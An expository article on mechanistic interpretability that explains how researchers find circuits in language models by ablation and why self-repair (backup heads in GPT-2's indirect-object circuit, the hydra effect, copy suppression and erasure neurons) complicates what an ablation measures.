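# Self-repair and redundancy in language models, and whether circuits are real parts

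## What a circuit explanation claims and what an ablation measures

Self-repair happens when researchers disable one part of a language model and other parts change what they contribute, so that the output suffers less than the disabled part's own contribution would suggest. It matters mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by taking the computation apart. Researchers in that field often explain a behaviour by a circuit, a small set of the network's components and the connections among them. They find and test circuits mostly by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what the model then does. If other components compensate, the test understates what the ablated component was doing. And if quite different sets of components can support the same behaviour, it is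 unclear how much finding one of them explains.

### How a transformer reaches a prediction

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel and carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

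Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and later components read from it whatever earlier ones have added. The usual description of attention stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one big matrix, but this comes to the same thing as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up. So every head counts as a separate term. After the last layer, the stream at a given position is

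r = e + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

where e is the token's starting vector and each C is the output of one component. The model then divides r by a factor S that grows with the overall size of r (a step called normalisation) and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If w is the row for some token, and one leaves aside a few fixed constants, that token's logit is

logit = (w·e + w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ) / S

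If we hold S fixed at its value on this input, the logit is the sum of the contributions from each component.

A transformer is harder to take apart than this suggests. Although the terms add, later ones depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that already contains everything the first eight layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons clear earlier information from the stream by reading it and adding its negative.

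### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers look for circuits by representing the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Its circuit for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" became the field's standard example. Nodes can also be smaller than attention heads and MLPs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes newer work that replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, which are directions in the model's activations that match some recognisable concept. Researchers then draw a separate graph connecting the features for each prompt.

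*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow in three steps. In its example, GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. First, researchers choose the behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a metric, here the probability of the years above 17 minus the probability of the rest. Second, they choose how fine the graph should be. Third, they run a long series of patching experiments, using a second, corrupted set of prompts that resemble the first but give the model no reason to prefer one ending over another. In each experiment, they run the model on a corrupted prompt, store the output of one component, run the model again on the original prompt with the stored output in place, and compare the metric. If the metric hardly changes, they remove the component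 from the graph.

Wang and colleagues did this by hand, with a refinement they named path patching. It swaps in a head's corrupted output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from the head to the logits, while other components that read from the head still receive its original output. They looked first for heads that act on the logits directly, then for heads that act on those heads, working back towards the input.

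ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, automates the third step. It begins with the full graph and visits the nodes from output to input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one, sends corrupted activations along the edge, and measures how much further the subgraph's predictions drift from those of the full model. In symbols, with G the full graph, H the current subgraph and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), it deletes an edge for good when

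D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and earlier manual work had found all 68. It was less steady elsewhere. The results depended heavily on which corrupted prompts went in, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, it did badly with corrupted activations and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

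Faster methods have followed. Barez and colleagues explain that edge attribution patching multiplies the gap between an edge's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the metric. This estimates every edge's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass per edge. However, the estimate is a linear approximation and can miss interactions. Other methods learn by gradient descent which edges to mask. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours, and the policy also works on a behaviour not included in training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the resulting circuit still varies with how the researcher defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

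### What goes in the component's place

"Removing" a component always means putting something else where its output was, and there are several candidates.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

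Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters a great deal. In the Mary-and-John task, every sentence repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would keep the information that some name occurs twice, which is most of what the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

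Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another prompt. Conmy and colleagues preferred this method because more interpretability projects had used it, and the replacement is at least a value the component actually produces. But single draws differ widely, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation. Papers also use the name for two different procedures. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses it only when the second prompt is drawn at random, and uses "counterfactual ablation" when the second prompt is a matched variant of the first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample" for the matched kind. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

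How different these operations are becomes clear on a common scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, work with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single attribute. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on its false twin. The midpoint is 5, and only the distance from the midpoint carries information about truth. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value v as a dose

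λ = 2(v − midpoint) / (own activation − twin's activation)

so that on the true statement the intact neuron sits at +1, a neuron with no truth signal at 0, and a neuron with the twin's activation at −1. Zero ablation in this invented case gives λ = 2(0 − 5)/2 = −5. It does not remove the signal; it inverts it five times over. If the dataset average happens to be 5, mean ablation lands exactly on 0. On another pair with activations 7 and 5, the same average lands on −1. Two researchers who both "ablate the neuron" can thus run very different experiments, and since either gets only a single point, neither can tell whether the rest of the model responds in proportion to the lost signal or switches on at some threshold.

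Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that an ablation can put the model into an internal state that no input would produce. The model was not trained to handle such states, so some of the effect measured by an ablation may be a reaction to the unusual state itself.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Causal inference has a notation for interventions of this kind, which McGrath and colleagues carry over to transformers. Write Y(u) for the output of interest on input u, usually one logit, and Y(u | do(Z = z′)) for the same output when the experimenter forces component Z to the value z′. Let z be the value Z would have taken anyway, M all the other components, m(u) their values in the intact run, and m̃ their values under the ablation. Then:

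- Total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u). Change the component and let everything after it respond. An ordinary ablation measures this.
- Direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u). Change the component and hold everything else at its original value.
- Indirect effect = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u). Put the component back and give the others the values they take under the ablation.

The direct effect is the change in the component's own share of the logit, w·C/S with S fixed, so one can often calculate it without running the model again. A head at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the final prediction, even if the prediction depends heavily on it, because its information must first pass through a later head.

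Direct and indirect effects do not generally add up to the total effect. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) proves the weaker relation that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. When the output is a plain sum, reversing a change only flips the sign of its direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects do add up to the total. The logits of a transformer are such a sum as long as S stays fixed. But an ablation usually changes the size of the residual stream, and therefore S, so the effects add up only approximately.

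Now take a head that adds to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating it removes its share, and it should also damage later components that relied on its output. The total loss ought to be at least as large as the direct loss. Rushing and Nanda often measured a smaller one, and they define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the head contributes 0.5 logits and its replacement output, taken from unrelated text, contributes roughly nothing. ΔDE is then about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, meaning that something else in the model made up for three fifths of the head's lost contribution.

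The 0.3 is a net figure. The formula gives the same answer whether a later head went from contributing nothing to contributing 0.3, a later neuron stopped subtracting 0.3, or S shrank and slightly enlarged every remaining share. The figure can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, and Rushing and Nanda treat that case as downstream breakage, meaning that later components did worse without the head.

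### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues introduced three tests for a proposed circuit. Let M now be the whole model, C the circuit, and C \ K the circuit without the set of components K. F(C) is the average score on the task when everything outside C is ablated, where the score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model, that is, if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. F(C) is measured with everything outside the circuit ablated, so a circuit is faithful only with respect to a particular kind of ablation.

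Completeness requires the circuit C and the model M to behave alike when the same components are removed from both. That is, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C. A faithful circuit can fail this test. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and gives the right answer if either one works. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But if all of C₁ is removed from both sides, the circuit is empty while the model still gives the right answer through C₂, which reveals that the circuit left C₂ out. Testing every subset is infeasible for a circuit of any substantial size because the number of subsets grows exponentially, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search for the subset with the largest difference.

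Minimality requires every component to contribute. For each component v in C, there should be some set K, not containing v, such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. The definition includes K to account for redundancy. In the toy model, removing one link of C₁ from the joint circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ changes nothing because C₂ alone is enough, but the same link is indispensable once C₂ has been removed.

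Automated methods tend to use a simpler notion of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal when removing any single component breaks its faithfulness, and gives an algorithm that provably finds such a circuit. C₁ ∪ C₂ is not locally minimal. An algorithm that deletes every component it can while preserving faithfulness will remove one chain and return the other, and which one it returns depends on where it starts. Local minimality therefore excludes the backups that Wang and colleagues' minimality allows a circuit to contain.

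### Four claims in one word

Decomposing a model into discrete circuits can involve four claims about "the circuit" for a behaviour: that this small part of the model is enough to produce the behaviour, that it includes every mechanism for the behaviour, that it behaves the same when the rest of the model changes, and that it can be combined with other circuits. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for another, and the three tests cover only some of them. Faithfulness bears on the first claim, and completeness can expose a second mechanism that the first one hid, but neither tests the last two claims. Those have their clearest basis in very simple models. For a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could write the output as a sum over paths from input to output, and argued that one can reason about each path independently and add up the results. This does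 not automatically hold in deeper models, where later components respond to earlier ones.

1. The circuit is localised: a small part of the model produces the behaviour. It would count against this if only subgraphs that take in much of the model came close to its full performance.
2. The circuit is unique: no substantially different part would do as well. Two faithful circuits with little overlap, found for the same behaviour on the same prompts, would count against it.
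3. The circuit works independently: what its components do does not hang on the state of the rest. The contrary finding would be that components inside the circuit change their contributions when something outside it changes, or that outside components step in when the circuit is damaged.
4. The circuit can be combined with others: a circuit found on one task keeps its function when a second task calls on it, or when a task needs two circuits at once. This fails if two circuits that are each faithful alone do not, once joined, reproduce the model's behaviour on a task that needs both.

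## Backup heads and the hydra effect: what was observed

Most circuit work assumes that a component contributes the same thing even when other components are removed. Wang and colleagues found evidence against this while checking their circuit for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When they removed the three heads they had found that write "Mary" into the output, GPT-2 Small still scored "Mary" above "John" by nearly the same margin. Two later studies, one on whole layers of a much larger model and one on single heads and ordinary text, also found compensation, though the results were messier in these broader settings.

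### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Each sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, so the right next word is the name that has appeared only once. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 logits.

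The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. A head's number gives its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first "John" and record its position |
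| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find "went" by way of the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
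| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The computation starts at the second "John", where the model has to detect that the name is a repeat. Duplicate token heads do this by attending directly to the first "John". Induction heads do it indirectly. In most text, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it, so here it would favour "went". In the IOI circuit, later heads use its output to detect that "John" is a repeat and to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this second use of induction heads comes about.

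S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) then carry the information to the end of the sentence. They attend from "to" back to the second "John", and what they write changes where the name movers attend. By swapping in the outputs these heads produce on altered sentences, Wang and colleagues separated two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of its first occurrence. The gap between the two names' logits came out close to

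gap ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Position counts for more than twice as much as identity.

The name movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy what they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers behave the same way, except that they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues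 speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

### Removing the name movers

Every class had several members, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not overlooked one. The gap shrank by 5%, although one would expect it to shrink drastically because no other heads had such large positive direct effects on the answer.

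Wang and colleagues then repeated their path-patching search in the model without name movers. Heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads. Of the rest, they kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2% and named them backup name movers. They admit that the cut-off is arbitrary and report that the exact choice of heads makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

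These eight heads behave in several different ways in the intact model. Four look like weak name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to "John" and mostly promotes "John", the wrong answer, and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. So "backup name mover" is a label for how a head's contribution changed in one experiment.

Both negative name movers also subtracted less from the right answer, and head 10.7 even began to add to it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later attributed 39% of the self-repair to these two heads. The net loss was therefore small both because some heads added more and because others subtracted less.

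Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout and measured how much the backup heads compensated. On their sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the gap from 2.57 logits to 2.29, a loss of 11%. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again, but kept the backup heads' outputs fixed at their values in the intact model. The gap fell by a further 0.57 (the same figure by coincidence), so the change in these heads had been helping to preserve it. Their contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice what the model lost when their outputs were fixed. Presumably other heads made up some of the difference.

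The name "backup" is also slightly unfortunate, because these heads already contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda likewise saw the backup heads moving names in intact models on text more general than IOI sentences.

Wang and colleagues' first search found the name movers, the three heads that write the answer, because path patching holds the other attention heads at their original outputs, so no later head can compensate. If they had searched by removing groups of heads and measuring the final score, these three would have seemed to account for only 5% of the model's performance.

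### Why the circuit needed a completeness test

The backup heads were a real example of what Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch. They illustrated the problem with a simpler circuit that had no backup or negative heads and only the clearest of the induction and duplicate token heads. Run alone, this circuit matched the whole model's score at least as closely as the 26-head circuit did. But when the name movers are removed from both, the simpler circuit has no heads left to write the answer, while the model performs almost as well as before.

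When Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads or random sets, the 26-head circuit matched the model much better than the simpler circuit did. It did about as badly as the simpler one when they chose the heads by greedy search, which adds one head at a time to the removed set, each time picking the head that most changes the circuit's score. The worst set found this way left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets are hard to interpret; one contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Adding the eight backup heads explained the model's behavior under the knockout that revealed them, but when other combinations were removed, something outside the 26 heads still made a large difference, and Wang and colleagues could not identify it.

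The MLPs, which the circuit leaves out, show a similar pattern. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first was knocked out, but knocking out all of them together pushed the gap to −1.1, meaning that the wrong name scored higher than the right one. This experiment cannot show whether the MLPs compensate for one another or each makes a contribution small enough for the model to do without.

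Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the IOI circuit in Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints from throughout their training. Every model they examined from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters had name movers, S-inhibition heads and heads that lower the logits of repeated tokens in its circuit. One difference was that the smallest of these models had no duplicate token heads in its circuit. Another was that the heads that lower logits helped with the task in Pythia, because they mostly acted on the wrong name.

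Tigges and colleagues also saw heads replace each other during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Task performance hardly changed, and the overall procedure of inhibition followed by copying stayed the same. They think self-repair may have helped keep performance stable, but did not test this. Replacement during training differs from replacement within a single run because training, unlike ablation, can change the weights.

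### Whole layers in a larger model

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step to keep it from relying too heavily on any one part. They also asked whether such compensation would appear outside the special case they studied.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed both points using a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model with the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. DeepMind had trained the model without any dropout, and it still compensated. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the dropout explanation. The result shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, but GPT-2's design includes dropout, which may still have added to the effect there.

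Their prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each of the 1,209 prompts gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt they took the token that the model scored highest and measured in two ways how much every attention layer and every MLP mattered to its logit:

- *Unembedding-based importance* is the layer's direct effect, read from its output in the intact model.
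- *Ablation-based importance* is the layer's total effect, measured by resample ablation.

If the model did not compensate for the ablation, the ablation figure should be at least as large as the unembedding figure. It was smaller for most prompts and layers, and the two figures correlated poorly outside the late layers.

To find out why ablating a layer did less damage than expected, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In their main example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the top token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit now lowered it less. They named the attention layer's response the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They concede in a footnote that the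 name does not quite fit, since sometimes only one head grows and it usually does not fully compensate for the lost one.

A few examples prove little, so they extended the measurement to every layer and every prompt. They defined the compensatory effect of an ablation as

CE = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

summed over all later attention layers and MLPs. For each ablated layer they then fitted a straight line, across the prompts, to the compensatory effect against the layer's original direct effect.

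At layer 23, the line accounted for 92% of the variance. Past layer 13, the slope was always below one, so on average the later layers restored less than the ablation removed. The response was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. The early layers did not fit the pattern, because ablating them does a lot of damage but removes almost no direct effect for later layers to replace. The last few layers have little after them that could compensate.

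The 92% figure measures how predictable the compensation is, not its size, which is given by the 70% slope. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, the line would account for 100% of the variance, but the model would still lose nine tenths of the contribution.

Direct and total effects can agree poorly even when the compensation is regular. Let D be the direct loss, and let the compensation be bD plus some noise. The net loss, or total effect, is then (1 − b)D minus the noise. As b approaches one, the part that depends on D disappears and the noise stays. If b is 0.7 and the linear fit accounts for 92% of the variance in the compensation, D accounts for about 68% of the variance in the net loss. If b is 0.9 with the same quality of fit, D accounts for only about 12%. The compensation for removing a layer can therefore be very predictable even when the layer's ablation score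 is nearly useless as a guide to its direct contribution.

McGrath and colleagues at one point attribute the 92% figure to the hydra effect, but their own breakdown by layer shows that almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLPs suppressing the top token less. Attention layers did more of the compensating when earlier layers were ablated. The study's best-known figure is therefore strong evidence of compensation, but weak evidence that later attention layers take over the work of earlier ones.

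Their toy model shows the difference between these two cases. Suppose an output y is the sum of x and a later term f, and x normally equals the input u. If f always equals −x, then y is 0 whether or not x is set to 0. If f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing, then y is u either way. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but in the first x had no net effect because f already cancelled it, while in the second x did contribute to y and f replaced that contribution.

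McGrath and colleagues studied only whole layers in one model, on one kind of prompt, and tracked only the logit of the top token. If layer 18 also supplied other information that later layers use, their measurements would not show whether layer 20 replaced it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller cuts might give cleaner results, so they ablated one attention head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA families. They used ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained, and ran a million tokens through the billion-parameter Pythia model. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

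They plotted each head's average direct effect against the average change in the logit when they ablated it. Without compensation, every head should lie on the line y = −x. Many heads lay between that line and the horizontal axis, which means that the logit fell by less than the head had contributed. This held even for some heads in the last layer of the billion-parameter Pythia model. Attention and MLPs run in parallel in that model, so only the final normalisation comes after these heads, and it can rescale what remains.

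Most heads make a large direct contribution on only a few tokens, and an average over all tokens hides this. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. They found self-repair there in many later-layer heads across the models, though the amount varied widely between heads. Selecting these tokens makes sense for studying what happens when a head matters, but the resulting averages are little evidence about the other 98%. Rushing and Nanda also expect the selection to exaggerate the part of the repair that comes from normalisation.

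The results were no cleaner when Rushing and Nanda made a smaller intervention, ablating individual heads of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and plotting each over 5,000 tokens. Two of these heads looked repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied by token from almost nothing to more than the head's whole contribution. In the latter case, removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. Other heads showed no clear relation between their direct effect and the change in logit after ablation. One of them, the fifteenth head in the model's twenty-first layer, often had large direct effects, which makes this more surprising than it would be in a head with negligible ones. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may be repairing the loss of this head almost completely.

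They conclude that the data don't support any rule of the form "late heads are 70% repaired", and that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation. Ahmad and colleagues have since disputed the second conclusion.

Self-repair is hard to summarize as an average percentage of a head's direct effect, because a few tokens with tiny direct effects can dominate the average. If a head's direct effect on a token is 0.01 logits and the rest of the model shifts by 0.3 logits, self-repair is 3,000% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the tokens with the highest direct effects and capped each percentage between 0 and 100. But capping can bias the average upward, because it turns every negative value into zero and leaves moderate positive ones unchanged. A quantity that fluctuated evenly around zero would have a positive average. The signs and rough sizes of their results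 are therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

The line at layer 23 in the work of McGrath and colleagues is tidier partly because that layer was the best of 32. The prompts also differ a great deal. All 1,209 factual prompts require the same kind of answer at the same point in the sentence, so the same layers may well supply it each time and the same later layers may respond. Across a million tokens of web pages, code and books, the model will use a given head for many different purposes. A layer's output also sums over all its heads, which may average out some of the variation seen in single heads. No one has run both designs on the same model, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

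### Heads that seem to get no repair

Rushing and Nanda mention induction heads and previous token heads as an apparent exception, because ablating them did not seem to trigger self-repair. They offer this as an anecdote, without figures, and suggest that these heads may do something so basic that the model has no alternative to them.

The reason may be simpler, at least for previous token heads. These heads mainly write information for other heads to read, so they have little direct effect on the logits, which leaves little for a measure of repaired direct effects to detect. Rushing and Nanda list the restriction to direct effects as a strong limitation of their work.

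Gong and colleagues used a measure without this restriction. They removed a set of heads, then held one further head at its intact output, and counted any additional loss of performance as repair that this head had been providing. They tested name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads. Their method for predicting which heads would compensate agreed with this measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, which included all four types of head, but the agreement was weak, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the induction heads that their method picked also did more to complete an induction circuit than randomly chosen heads did. These results are evidence against the idea that induction heads get no repair. They do not show how much repair induction heads get, and the original anecdote could still be right that it is less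 than name movers get.

### Does imperfect repair spare circuit discovery?

If ablation understates what a component does, a search that relies on ablation may discard components that belong in the circuit. McGrath and colleagues ran into this problem because they had set out to automate ablation studies along the lines of ACDC. They found it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablations still provide some information.

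Rushing and Nanda make a stronger version of the argument. A circuit search only has to decide whether to include each component, and the importance of components is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few matter enormously and most hardly matter at all. Suppose a researcher keeps every head whose removal causes a loss of more than 0.1 logits, and self-repair hides 70% of each loss. A head that contributes 2 logits still shows a loss of 0.6 and is kept. A head that contributes 0.2 logits shows a loss of 0.06 and is dropped, but omitting it does less harm.

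This is a good argument for ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda found that repair was usually partial. They accept that it is weaker on narrow sets of prompts, where repair can be complete or more than complete. They also accept that it is weaker if some heads get much more repair than others, because borderline heads may then end up on the wrong side of the threshold. The first concession is a large one, because circuit researchers nearly always work with narrow sets of prompts. In the IOI task, removing the three most important heads for writing the answer together reduced performance by 5%. A heavy tail does not help when the heads that lose their apparent importance are the ones in the tail.

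### Later evidence on when compensation appears

Two studies from 2026 suggest that compensation is a fairly specific response to which component is missing, rather than a general reaction to being disturbed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads in GPT-2 Small for ones at a similar depth to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage and shifted the output similarly. Removing these trios did not make the known backup heads stand out, whereas removing the name movers did. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablating a block of layers in a hybrid vision model with disturbances of the same size at the same place that are unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the content of the missing block and not on the size of the disturbance, which indicates that the effect is not confined to language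 models.

Other recent work suggests that part of the effect recorded in ablation studies is already present before ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. In such a model, ablating a layer should also remove some of the opposition to it, so the measured effect would look smaller than the layer's own contribution.

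This cannot be the whole explanation of the backup heads, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in two model families, one of which was GPT-2. But they compared whole layers, which could miss opposition between individual heads. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads and found that seven already opposed the name movers in the intact model.

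## Where the compensation comes from: released suppression, other heads and rescaling

Self-repair can come from other components subtracting less, other components adding more, or a change in the normalisation factor S. All three happen, and their proportions vary a great deal between models.

### Heads that subtract less

The best understood case is head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* that this head does much the same job on ordinary web text as on IOI sentences. For example, given the prefix "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next token because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

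This produces self-repair because the head's attention depends on the prediction. In the Mary-and-John sentence, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream. Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" because the stream predicts it, and subtracts from the "Mary" logit. Without the name movers, the stream predicts "Mary" much less strongly, so the head attends less to "Mary" and subtracts less.

Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues worked out where the head would attend if the model were predicting exactly that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it would attend most to the same token. They also worked out what the head would suppress when attending to each token, and for 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten it lowered most. On web text, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained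 when they deleted everything the head does except this suppression. They could not say when or how strongly the head acts in a given context.

Suppression heads also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, the later head 11.10 has a weaker prediction to act on, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more.

Released suppression can compensate only for roughly the amount originally suppressed. A head that subtracts 0.4 logits from a token in the intact model can restore at most about 0.4, unless it starts to increase that token's logit.

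### Neurons that erase

MLPs can do the same thing. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but if we zero-ablate it, the later component may have nothing to subtract, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. The measured self-repair is 0.7x, although no other component has taken over the early component's function. The self-repair requires the later component to depend on the early one. If a third component drove both, ablating the early one would leave the subtraction in place, and there would be no self-repair.

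To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and examined the final MLP layer on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. A few neurons accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the most helpful neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though the layer as a whole mostly raised it.

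This repair is sparse only in a loose sense. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons hardly change, while the other 40% shift a little in both directions and largely cancel out. The top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. The top neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. It would therefore be hard to make a fixed list of erasure neurons like Wang and colleagues' list of backup heads.

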